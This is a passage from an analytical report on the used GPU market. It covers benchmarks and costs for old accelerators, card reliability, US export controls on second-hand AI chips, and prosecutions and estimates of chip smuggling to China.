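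Cao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on groups of 16 V100s. The table gives total tokens per second for all users.

| Test | 16 V100s | 128 V100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s | 8 B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompts, short answers | 189 | 1,512 | 8,642 | 19,885 | 37,045 |
| Short prompts, long answers | 317 | 2,536 | 5,366 | 10,372 | 24,695 |
| Sampled real conversations | 440 | 3,520 | 3,402 | 5,265 | 41,857 |

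The full 128-GPU cluster apparently matched eight A100s on real conversations, but the team probably didn't measure this, since every figure for 128 GPUs is exactly eight times the figure for 16. The A100s and H100s also ran a much older version of vLLM than the B200s. The B200s were about twice as fast as the H100s in the first two tests but eight times as fast in the third, which suggests that newer software would have improved the A100 and H100 results too.

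Assuming American electricity prices and three years of use, Cao and colleagues estimate that long answers cost 15 cents per million tokens on V100s, 11 cents on used A100s, 16 cents on used H100s and 26 cents on new B200s. The V100 figure includes only the GPUs. Adding the rest of the $22,000 cluster raises it to about 21 cents.

Electricity could raise the cost much further. The paper doesn't state the cluster's power draw, but its carbon figures imply about 1 kilowatt-hour per million tokens for long answers, roughly ten times as much as the H100s use. At the measured speed, that is only 60 watts per V100 before cooling, and the same calculation gives 60 watts in every V100 test, even one where the GPUs ran a smaller model at high speed. This is implausibly low for a GPU with a 300-watt limit, especially since the paper's H100 figures imply more than 400 watts each.

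If the V100s really drew 300 watts, a million tokens would take 5 kilowatt-hours and cost about 60 cents in electricity alone. Running the whole cluster for a year would cost $48,000, more than twice the price of the hardware. The true figure is probably in between. Cao and colleagues cite a commercial price of 88 cents per million tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model, so the V100s might still make a profit, but a much smaller one than the paper suggests.

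By the paper's own figures, the 70-billion-parameter model produced about 41 times as much carbon per token on V100s as on B200s, with long prompts and the same electricity supply. Cao and colleagues conclude that such clusters belong where electricity is cheap and clean. They also warn that buyers who copy them could push up the price of V100s. CMP 170HX prices did rise from about $200 to over $1,100 after the memory discovery.

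### Does mining damage graphics cards?

Some gamers believe that mining ruins a card because it runs day and night. Others think mining is gentler than gaming, because a steady temperature puts less strain on solder joints and miners often lower the voltage to save electricity. Both arguments are physically plausible, but neither is evidence of how many cards fail.

Large studies comparing former mining cards with gaming cards of the same model and age are hard to find. The forum tester's eight CMP 170HXs provide a little evidence. All eight passed a full memory check, their speeds differed by less than 2.5 percent, and none failed during the tests. If years of mining slowed chips down, some would probably have been noticeably slower than others. But the cards were rented, and their owner had presumably removed any bad ones. niconiconi's card broke and needed a circuit-board repair.

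A gaming card's fans wear out, and the paste and pads that carry heat away from its chips can dry out. The card then overheats and slows down, which an owner could mistake for chip damage. New fans and fresh paste usually fix the problem. Memory that has run very hot for years is a more serious worry, especially on the RTX 3080 and 3090, whose memory was known for high temperatures during mining.

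The evidence for accelerators is better. Besides the supercomputing center that replaced fewer than 1 percent of its A100s and H100s a year, Cao and colleagues cite a study of Titan, an older supercomputer. About 90 percent of its GPUs survived five years, so roughly 2 percent failed each year. DumpsterCluster lost one of its 128 V100s in a year, but one failure is too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could easily be 3 or 4 percent. The team had also rejected weak GPUs before installing the rest.

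DumpsterCluster's other used parts gave more trouble than its GPUs. Of 58 incidents that year, 50 needed only a reset or restart. The other eight were failures of one GPU, two network cards and five processors. Cao and colleagues divide all eight by the number of GPUs to get a "device failure rate" of 6.25 percent, which makes the GPUs look much less reliable than they were. If both processor sockets in each server were filled, about one in six processors failed. In Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer upgrades eight-V100 private AI server*, the owner traced crashes to a bad power supply.

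### Fine-tuning, training and the cost of power

Old cards can also fine-tune existing models. Full training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, but fine-tuning can use less memory if the original weights are stored at 4 bits each and left unchanged while a small set of extra weights is trained. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters then fits on a 10- or 12-gigabyte card, and two RTX 3090s can fine-tune one with 70 billion, though slowly.

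Used cards can train small models from scratch. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text, so a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. One RTX 3090 running at 40 percent of its top speed would finish in seven weeks and use about $50 of electricity. Eight of them in a good server might take a week.

Communication between cards becomes a serious problem when the model no longer fits on one card. Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 112 gigabytes of memory, so the cards must split the work and exchange corrections to the weights at every step. At 16 bits each, these corrections total 14 gigabytes, which take 14 seconds to send once over a 1-gigabyte-per-second riser but less than a tenth of a second over the A100's NVLink. A broken card also does more harm in training than in serving users, because the whole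 group may have to return to its last saved copy.

DumpsterCluster is far too slow to train the largest models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DumpsterCluster would need nearly 190 years to do that many at 40 percent of its top speed, even if its links caused no delay.

Electricity costs alone don't always rule out old cards. About 17 RTX 3080s match an H100's peak arithmetic speed but draw 4.6 kilowatts more. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $4,900 a year. Even if the RTX 3080s were free, the electricity savings from a used H100 would take four years to cover its $20,000 price.

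That calculation changes when a data center has no spare power. At CoreWeave's expected revenue per kilowatt, the extra 4.6 kilowatts could bring in about $46,000 a year. A large cloud company would lose money running RTX 3080s even if they were free, but the cards could be a good deal for a university laboratory or hobbyist with spare power.

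## How export law treats a second-hand chip

Whether a dealer can legally ship a used GPU to a laboratory abroad depends on the chip's performance, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The chip's age and previous ownership make no difference, so a used A100 needs a license wherever a new one does.

### Why the controls follow the chip

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a part of the EAR, applies the regulations to everything in the United States and to "all U.S. origin items wherever located". It has no exemption for used goods, and items stay covered however many times they are resold.

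The EAR covers Nvidia's Taiwanese-made accelerators through the foreign direct product rule, even though they don't have US origin. To fall under the rule, a chip must be the product of certain US technology or software, or come from a factory whose major equipment is such a product. It must also be on the US list of advanced chips. An A100 that went straight from Taiwan to Germany meets both conditions, so it falls under the same rules as one in Texas. The rule applies to destinations worldwide, and Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS kept that scope in November 2026 while rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule.

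An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no license. Weaker cards may not be subject to the EAR at all once they are abroad. For example, Samsung made the RTX 3090's chip in South Korea, and the card isn't on the advanced list. A German owner can therefore probably sell one to a Brazilian buyer without US law applying, as long as controlled American parts make up no more than a quarter of its value. A sale to a buyer in Russia needs a license because a broader foreign direct product rule applies.

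### Exports, reexports and transfers

A dealer in Dallas who ships eight used A100s to a university in Munich has exported them. If the university later sells them to a company in Istanbul, that shipment is a reexport. If the company then sells them to another firm across town, that sale is an in-country transfer. None of these sales would normally need a license, but each would if its buyer had a Chinese parent company.

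An in-country transfer covers any change of end user or end use within a foreign country, even if the chips stay where they are. For example, if a lender takes over a failed neocloud's cluster in Malaysia and brings in a new operator, the end user changes. Since 19 November 2026, such a transfer has needed a license unless the exemption for companies with a US parent applies.

US law treats a shipment routed through a third country as an export to its final destination. Chips sent from Dallas to Hong Kong by way of Kuala Lumpur, for example, count as an export to Hong Kong from the start.

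A sale between two companies inside the United States needs no export license, whatever the chip model, since it is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. Handing a chip to a foreign citizen inside the country is not an export either, though showing them controlled technology or source code is. A Chinese company's American data center can also buy used A100s, because the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies applies only outside the United States.

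A seller who knows that the buyer plans to ship the chips to China without a license breaks the law by selling them, even if the delivery address is in New Jersey. Stoa limits its marketplace to American trades, which spares it most licensing work, but it still has a reason to ask where the hardware is going.

### The limits for advanced chips

The US control list gives each type of item a code. Advanced chips have the code 3A090, and computers and circuit boards containing them have the code 4A090. The limits depend mainly on total processing performance:

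TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

Datasheets already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest result. The calculation excludes the doubled speeds Nvidia also advertises for "sparse" data, in which half the numbers are zeros.

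Some limits also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the thresholds below. A chip falls under a paragraph if it meets both conditions in any row for that paragraph.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
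| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered only chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes a second, so slowing the A800's links was enough to exempt it. The 2023 rule dropped the link test and added performance density, which makes it harder to get around the limits by buying many smaller chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other export-control codes. Many servers have a different main code, often one for encryption, but the .z paragraphs still apply the chip controls to a server full of A100s.

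A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers is exempt from 3A090.a and 3A090.b if its TPP is under 4,800. At 4,800 or more, even a gaming chip falls under 3A090.a, though a license exception can sometimes allow the export after notice to BIS.

The table applies these tests to the cards discussed so far and a few close relatives, using the makers' advertised speeds.

| Card | Calculation | TPP | Performance density | Result |
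|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 5700 XT | 19.5 × 16 | 312 | 1.24 | Below the limits |
| RTX 3080 | 119 × 16 | 1,904 | 3.03 | Below the limits |
| V100 | 125 × 16 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Below the limits |
| RTX 3090 | 142 × 16 | 2,272 | 3.62 | Exempt as a gaming card |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 2.91 | Below the limits |
| A40 | 149.7 × 16 | 2,395 | 3.81 | 3A090.b |
| RTX 3090 Ti | 160 × 16 | 2,560 | 4.07 | Exempt as a gaming card |
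| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 × 8 | 5,285 | 8.69 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | 19.45 | 3A090.a |

The speed used here for the RTX 3090 is twice the 71 trillion operations a second that matters for most AI work, because the law counts a chip's highest speed, whether or not anyone uses it. The card reaches that speed when it also keeps its running totals in 16 bits, which is faster but less accurate.

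Nearly all the cards that mined Ethereum fall outside 3A090. The fastest gaming card of that period, the RTX 3090 Ti, has little more than half the TPP at which a card loses the exemption. The RTX 4090 exceeds that threshold, but it went on sale in October 2022, a month after Ethereum mining ended.

The exemption covers the RTX 3090 but not the A40, although both use the same chip design and their speeds differ by about 5 percent. Nvidia sold the A40 for servers, so a dealer generally needs a license or a license exception to ship a used one to China. A dealer needs neither under this entry to ship a used RTX 3090 there.

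The V100's TPP is above 1,600, but the GPU is within the limits because its chip is so large that its performance density stays under 3.2. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that no Nvidia data-center GPU released before 2019 exceeds the limits, while most released since 2020 do. A dealer could therefore probably ship a cluster like DumpsterCluster to an ordinary civilian buyer in China without a license, but would first need to check a separate limit for whole computers, which is based on 64-bit arithmetic.

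The CMP 170HX is harder to classify, because Nvidia advertised its mining speed but not its AI speed. Xing measured 6 trillion operations a second, which would give a TPP of about 100. The unlocked cards described on Nvidia's forum ran at 163 trillion, for a TPP of 2,608. The hardware's theoretical maximum is a TPP of about 3,200, and because the formula uses theoretical speed, BIS could argue that this figure applies even to a locked card.

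At a total processing performance of either 2,608 or 3,200, the CMP 170HX's export status depends on its purpose. Nvidia marketed the card for mining, which suggests it is exempt, but it uses the same silicon as the A100, which Nvidia designed for data centers. A dealer who advertises unlocked cards for AI servers makes the exemption harder to defend, and would be wise to ask BIS for a formal classification before exporting any.

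Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, except while the memory shares a package with a processor. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the type of memory in an 80-gigabyte A100 generally exceeds that paragraph's limit. Someone who removed the memory stacks from a dead A100 could therefore need a license to export them.

### When a gaming card needs a license

Cards below the 3A090 limits can still need a license because of their destination, user or intended use. Chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second fall under a lower code, 3A991.p, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Only a few countries face restrictions under that code. However, any foreign-made item on the control list falls under the special rules for Russia and Belarus, and similar rules apply to Iran. A used RTX 3080 that can be shipped to Germany without a license therefore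 needs one to go to Moscow.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions to which even ordinary goods can be sent only with a license. For some of them, the rules cover foreign-made items that would otherwise fall outside the EAR. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by those on it, but its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put that change on hold until 9 November 2026. A dealer now has to check whether BIS extended the suspension.

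The control on Chinese supercomputers could apply to old gaming cards sold in bulk. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. About 5,600 RTX 3090s would reach the 32-bit figure. A seller who knows that the cards will go into such a system needs a license, even though no single card would need one. The control also covers parts for repairing or refurbishing a supercomputer, so it could apply to just a few replacement cards.

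### License requirements in December 2026

For used A100s and H100s, the main requirements are now as follows.

| Sale | License? | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Within the United States | No | Not applicable |
| United States to a buyer in China | Yes | Case by case if the exporter meets the conditions, otherwise presumption of denial |
| Another country to China, or within China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
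| To a Chinese-owned company anywhere else outside the United States | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer has a US parent and the seller files reports | Depends on the buyer and the use |
| To Germany or Japan | Normally no | Not applicable |

The November rule also restored license requirements for two broader groups of countries, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

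BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers outside China still applied. Some companies had thought it lapsed when the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. The guidance allows genuine data-center operators to continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of chips they already have. "Disposal" may cover scrapping an old cluster, but reading it as permission to resell one to a Chinese-owned company would be risky, because the resale would be a new transaction.

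The November rule's control on remote computing applies to whoever holds the chips, including second-hand buyers. It requires a license when a data center, or a group of linked ones, supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s. Core 4's retired cluster of 9,600 A100s has four times that amount. If a buyer installed it in Europe for European customers and later rented all of it to a Chinese company, the change of use would require a license even though the chips never moved.

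Data centers that supplied that much computing power before the rule must obtain a license by 17 February 2027 or face future export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show online shoppers.

The case-by-case policy for China applies only to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The A100, H100 and H200 all meet both limits, so on paper an American dealer could apply to export used A100s to Shanghai.

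In practice, the conditions suit only the chip's maker. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires each applicant to report how many units of the product have shipped to American customers, and to show that the total computing power exported to China stays below half the computing power of those units. A dealer with 64 old servers lacks these figures, which Nvidia has. The applicant must also have an American laboratory test a sample from every shipment, and provide details of the buyer's security and any remote users. A dealer could easily show that selling five-year-old chips takes no factory capacity from American customers, but would still have to meet the other conditions.

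The H20's TPP is 1 percent below the 2,400 limit, so the chip isn't on the advanced list. The government instead restricted it in 2025 by sending Nvidia a letter. Such a letter binds the company that receives it. It probably doesn't cover a dealer reselling H20s from a third country, but the dealer would be taking a large risk by not asking BIS first.

### Who is liable after a resale

Suppose the neocloud with 64 used A100s sells them to an ITAD firm in Ohio. The firm sells them to a broker in Singapore, who ships them to Shenzhen without a license.

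The broker illegally reexported the chips. The broker's location outside the United States is no defense, because US law still covers the chips. The ITAD firm is liable if it shipped to Singapore after 19 November without the license now required. It would also be liable for an earlier shipment if it knew what the broker planned. The neocloud made a lawful domestic sale and is not liable unless it knew that someone would divert the chips.

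*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and server builders aren't responsible for what happens after distributors or resellers sell the chips on, unless they know that a reseller intends to divert them. Each resale is a separate transaction, and the seller has to obtain any necessary license. A former owner normally has no right to inspect the hardware or the new owner's records.

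Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it from evidence that a seller ignored obvious facts or avoided learning them. When there are signs of possible diversion, known as red flags, the seller must ask questions before going ahead. It also can't "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff not to ask where a customer's data center is.

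BIS can impose a civil penalty on a company that exports chips without a required license, even if the company did not know it needed one. A criminal conviction requires a willful violation and can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Later buyers can be liable too, because the EAR forbid anyone to buy, sell, store or service an item knowing that it was exported illegally. This rule still applies each time a diverted H100 is resold inside China. The Shenzhen buyer in the example probably knows about the illegal export, and the next buyer might too.

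Enforcement is harder than establishing liability. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies on its own, but criminal cases require the Justice Department to indict people and often to extradite them. BIS can also cut a foreign company off from American goods. That would hurt an established distributor, but the owner of a shell company can set up another company.

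These rules suit a market in which Nvidia sells to a few large customers who keep what they buy. They work less well after several resales, because each seller may know only the next buyer. A chip can therefore pass through a chain of honest sellers and still be diverted, with only the last seller liable. Making Nvidia liable for every later sale would give it a strong reason to track its chips, but Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip's paperwork through many small resellers in different countries.

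### BIS guidance for dealers

In May 2025 BIS published guidance on preventing the diversion of advanced chips. It recommends that sellers find out when a new customer was founded, who owns it, and who will use the chips and for what. Red flags include a company founded after the October 2022 controls with no record of buying such chips, an address that doesn't suit the business, and a data center whose operator can't show that it has enough power, cooling and space.

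The power check is useful because it is hard to fake cheaply. At about 1 kilowatt each, 64 A100s need roughly 64 kilowatts, far more than a small office can supply. But the check works best when the buyer is also the user. A legitimate broker who buys for stock may not know which data center the chips will go to, and many legitimate second-hand dealers are small, new companies. A seller that treated every such customer as a smuggler would have little business left, so it mainly needs to find out whether the customer can give a credible answer and support it with documents.

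The November 2026 rule made some of this advice mandatory. Chip exporters and data centers must now investigate whether anyone in China or another arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. BIS has no lighter standard for used hardware, so a dealer selling eight old A100s in Singapore has much the same duties as a distributor selling 8,000 new ones, with far less money for legal advice.

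### The law in China and transit countries

China does not enforce US export controls. A dealer in Shenzhen who sells a used A100 without the required US license does not break Chinese law by doing so. But bringing the chip into the country without declaring it is smuggling, and Beijing's own limits on H200 imports give customs officers another reason to inspect shipments. Hong Kong doesn't enforce unilateral US controls either.

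Singapore takes a similar position on other countries' unilateral controls, but lying about the buyer can still be a crime there. Prosecutors have brought fraud charges over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Malaysia has gone further and, since July 2025, has required a permit to export or transship American high-performance AI chips. A dealer who sends used H100s from Penang to Shenzhen without a permit may break Malaysian law as well as the EAR.

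BIS states explicitly that obeying local law is no defense under the EAR. A Hong Kong company can therefore violate US law with a sale that is legal in Hong Kong. It may never face a penalty unless it has American customers, suppliers or bank accounts, or its owners travel to a country that might extradite them.

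## Resellers in the smuggling cases and the share of used hardware

US export law treats used accelerators like new ones, so prosecutors don't have to prove whether a smuggled chip was used. Their public accounts list models, quantities and bank transfers, but rarely the hardware's condition. Researchers therefore have to estimate the used share from prices, suppliers and release dates.

### Janford Realtor and Bitworks

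On 19 November 2025, federal agents arrested four men in Florida, Alabama and California. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) accuses them of conspiring since September 2023 to send Nvidia accelerators to China without licenses. Two of the men, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which never took part in a real estate deal. Prosecutors say it was a front for buying GPUs.

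According to *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025), Ho, Li and a third man, Jing Chen, allegedly found customers in China and placed orders through Janford and another American company. Ho and others then allegedly bought the GPUs from American vendors, including one that belonged to the fourth defendant, Brian Raymond of Huntsville, Alabama. Prosecutors say the group used fake contracts and false paperwork to ship the goods through Malaysia and Thailand, and received over $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

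The indictment covers four exports. In the first two, between October 2024 and January 2025, 400 A100s reached China. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The government wants to keep the H200s.

Each defendant faces one charge of conspiring to break export law and one of conspiring to launder money, but the other charges differ considerably.

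| Defendant | Alleged role | Export counts | Smuggling counts | Money-laundering counts | Day after arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | Co-owner of Janford, bought GPUs | 4 | 3 | 9 | In custody |
| Raymond | Supplied GPUs | 2 | 1 | 7 | Released on bond |
| Li | Co-owner of Janford, found customers | 1 | 1 | 0 | In custody, awaiting a hearing |
| Chen | Found customers | 1 | 1 | 0 | In custody |

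*Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reported in December 2026 that a Tampa man who used the fake real estate office had admitted federal export violations. Both Ho and Chen lived in Tampa. His plea doesn't prove the charges against the other three, who are presumed innocent unless they plead guilty or are convicted.

Raymond's sales to Janford were domestic, so the case against him depends on prosecutors' claim that he knew where the GPUs were going.

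The indictment does not name Raymond's company, but Raymond's LinkedIn page says he runs Bitworks, a GPU dealer in Huntsville. By its own account, Bitworks began in 2015 with a rack-mounted machine that held eight GPUs for mining cryptocurrency. The machine sold for under $2,000 and became popular with Ethereum miners. The company later supplied GPUs for AI, using relationships it had built with manufacturers and distributors.

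Like CoreWeave and Hive, Bitworks moved from mining to AI, but it sold hardware instead of renting it out. The 400 A100s may never have been used for mining, though, since most Ethereum miners used much cheaper gaming cards.

### Were the 400 A100s new or used?

The Department of Justice did not say in its announcement whether the A100s were new or used. No published account of the case settles the question, though some hints suggest they were new and others suggest they were used.

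Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* reports that Bitworks acquired the hardware legally and that the defendants bought from "official channels", which would normally mean new stock. The Department of Justice's announcement contains nothing to support that detail. Tom's Hardware also calls Raymond the leader of the operation, although prosecutors brought more charges against Ho. Gerut mentions another unnamed American supplier, so some of the A100s may not have passed through Raymond's company.

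Bitworks could have supplied new or refurbished cards, since its website offers both and describes the company as an authorized Nvidia partner. The oldest accelerator it advertises by name is the H100, so the site doesn't show where it would have found A100s.

The payments are weak evidence that the A100s were used. If all $3.89 million went toward the 400 A100s, they cost about $9,700 each, slightly less than the $10,000 to $15,000 that one dealer gives as the price of a new A100 in 2023. Some of the money was probably for the later orders, which would make the price per A100 even lower. But the customers may also have paid in ways that prosecutors didn't count, and dealers may have cut the price of new A100s by late 2024, when the design was four years old. Peters reports in *Feds charge four with illegally smuggling Nvidia AI chips to China* that Janford paid Raymond's company nearly $2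 million. That would be a used price of about $5,000 each for 400 A100s, but nobody has said how many of them Raymond supplied or what else the payment covered.

Nvidia's response to the charges is also weak evidence that used chips were involved. A spokesperson, John Rizzo, told Peters that even small sales of older products "on the secondary market are subject to strict scrutiny and review". That would be an odd way to describe A100s that had gone straight from Nvidia to an authorized dealer. But Rizzo was answering reporters within about a day of the arrests, and companies often use "secondary market" loosely for any sale they didn't make themselves.

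Rizzo did not explain who carries out this scrutiny, and 400 A100s apparently reached China over several months before anyone intervened. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* quotes an earlier statement in which Nvidia said that gray-market resale of "previously-owned products" would be a burden on its business. That gives Nvidia a reason to dislike the trade but no way to monitor it.

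### EarthMade Computer

The next dealer to face charges, Greg Lui, did far more business. Agents arrested Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer in southern California, on 1 October 2026. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the Department of Justice accuses him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send restricted servers to China. An FBI official also said the technology was sold to the Chinese government. Prosecutors have not yet proved any of the three charges against Lui.

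*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) gives more detail from the indictment. In 2023 and 2024, EarthMade allegedly sent servers to Malaysia and Singapore under documents that named permitted users, and partners there sent them on to China. Two Malaysian shipping companies paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies are normally paid to move goods, so payments of that size to a computer dealer look suspicious in themselves.

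The Department of Justice didn't say who made the servers or whether they were new or used, but the price of one order suggests that those servers were new. Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each, and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Eight new H100s at $30,000 each would cost $240,000, and the rest of the server could easily account for the other $41,000. A used server with eight A100s would have cost far less.

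Used H100s could have fetched a similar price during the 2024 shortage, but few owners had reason to sell. The first large clusters were only about a year old, and most buyers were still waiting for theirs. EarthMade's website also advertises servers built on Supermicro hardware, as an ordinary dealer in new equipment would. So the servers were very probably new.

$300 million would buy nearly 1,100 servers at $281,000 each. If each held eight GPUs, EarthMade sent more than 8,000 accelerators to China, about 20 times as many as the Janford group.

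### Where the other smugglers got their chips

The supplier is clearer in other cases. A buyer named Hsu, acting through a company called Hao Global, agreed to buy over 7,000 H100s and H200s for around $160 million, according to The Wire China. The seller was the computer maker Lenovo, which calls the deal a standard domestic sale to a customer who lied about its identity. The GPUs were almost certainly new, since they were priced at roughly $23,000 each and came from a company that supplies Nvidia systems to data centers. The Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says that Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million from China and disguised the goods in shipping documents.

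The largest case also involves new servers, and a Supermicro contractor has pleaded guilty in it, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

Some buyers tried to order new servers and failed. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three men who allegedly posed as suppliers to customers in Thailand. In October 2023, one of them ordered 750 servers for $170 million, including 600 with chips that needed a license for export to China. A company's compliance checks stopped the purchase. The group then tried to buy another 500 servers, but that attempt also failed. In March 2024, one of the men drafted a pitch for new partners, and another replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

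No published account of these cases documents a diverted accelerator that had a previous user, such as one from a retired cluster or a bankruptcy sale. The Janford A100s are the most plausible candidates. The lack of a confirmed example is only modest evidence that used accelerators are rarely diverted, because prosecutors have little reason to mention that a chip was used even when they know it.

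### How Epoch AI estimated the total

Individual cases can't show how much hardware reached China altogether. The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

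Smuggled chips would supply about a third of China's AI computing power at the central estimate and most of it at the top of the range. The estimate leaves out data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

Epoch AI built two models of the same flow of smuggled chips. The diversion model counts chips as they leave lawful supply chains, and the resale model counts them as they change hands in China. "Resale" here covers both new and used chips. It includes a Shenzhen broker's sale of a new H100 to the chip's first user, and a shell company's transfer of a chip to the Chinese firm that set up the shell.

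The diversion model starts with indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025. Together they describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, worth 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then adjusts for exaggeration and for cases that nobody has discovered:

smuggled computing power = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The two cases that are by far the largest on the list are the allegations against the Supermicro defendants, which involve about 80,000 chips, and those concerning Megaspeed, which involve about 50,000. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the at least 136,000 GPUs the company imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia counted at its sites. The missing chips aren't necessarily in China, so Epoch AI allows for anywhere from none to all 50,000 having gone there. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers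 reached China.

The middle of those ranges, less a further 20 percent for inaccurate reports, is about 153,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that investigators and reporters have found a quarter of all smuggling. Dividing by a quarter gives about 610,000, reasonably close to the 530,000 that the full model produces from thousands of random draws.

The estimated total depends most on the detection rate. If investigators had found 10 percent of smuggling, the same 153,000 would imply a total of 1.5 million, but at 80 percent the total would be only 190,000. Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. It based the middle value partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities detect about 25 percent and 33 percent of cases respectively. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators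 who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments from the records. This reasoning seems sound for a company like EarthMade, which has bank accounts and purchase orders, but less convincing for someone who buys a few used cards for cash.

The EarthMade case fits the view that much of the smuggling in 2023 and 2024 was still hidden in April 2026, though one case can't establish a detection rate. The case covers those two years but became public only in October 2026, and the company doesn't appear in Epoch AI's list. Unless the list already includes the servers under another name, a $300 million scheme had gone unreported for about two years.

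The resale model starts from reports about sellers in China:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × average chips sold per seller ÷ share of the trade that uses such sellers

For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers each handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that 82 percent of smuggled chips passed through them. In a typical case, 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each would handle 117,000 chips, and including chips that bypass the sellers brings the total to 143,000. A few very large dealers would pull the total higher. For the months in 2025 when Washington blocked H20 sales, Epoch AI allows for up to 40,000 chips per seller a year, because the Financial Times reported that one dealer did nearly $400 million of business in that period.

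The resale model's middle estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Recirculation of used hardware could make this estimate too high. If one dealer sells an A100 to another, who sells it to a university, both dealers' sales volumes include the same chip. An A100 that entered China lawfully in 2021 would also count as smuggled if its owner sold it through one of these dealers in 2024.

Epoch AI combines the models by averaging their random draws, with more weight on diversion. The combined range is narrower than either model's own, which would be justified if the models' errors were unrelated. But both models depend heavily on the same kind of reporting, and five cases appear in both lists. Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the $1 billion in sales that the Financial Times found may involve the same servers as the Supermicro case. The true uncertainty range is therefore probably somewhat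 wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Epoch AI compares its results with two earlier estimates. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, extended their work to 2025. The table gives middle estimates with 90 percent ranges, in thousands.

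| Period | Measure | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Chips | CNAS: 136 (17–772) | 169 (66–440) |
| 2024 | H100-equivalents | CNAS: 103 (13–599) | 159 (64–419) |
| 2025 | Chips | ChinaTalk: 216 (123–388) | 280 (110–751) |
| 2025 | H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| Both years | Chips | Combined: 378 (191–1,012) | 466 (211–1,086) |
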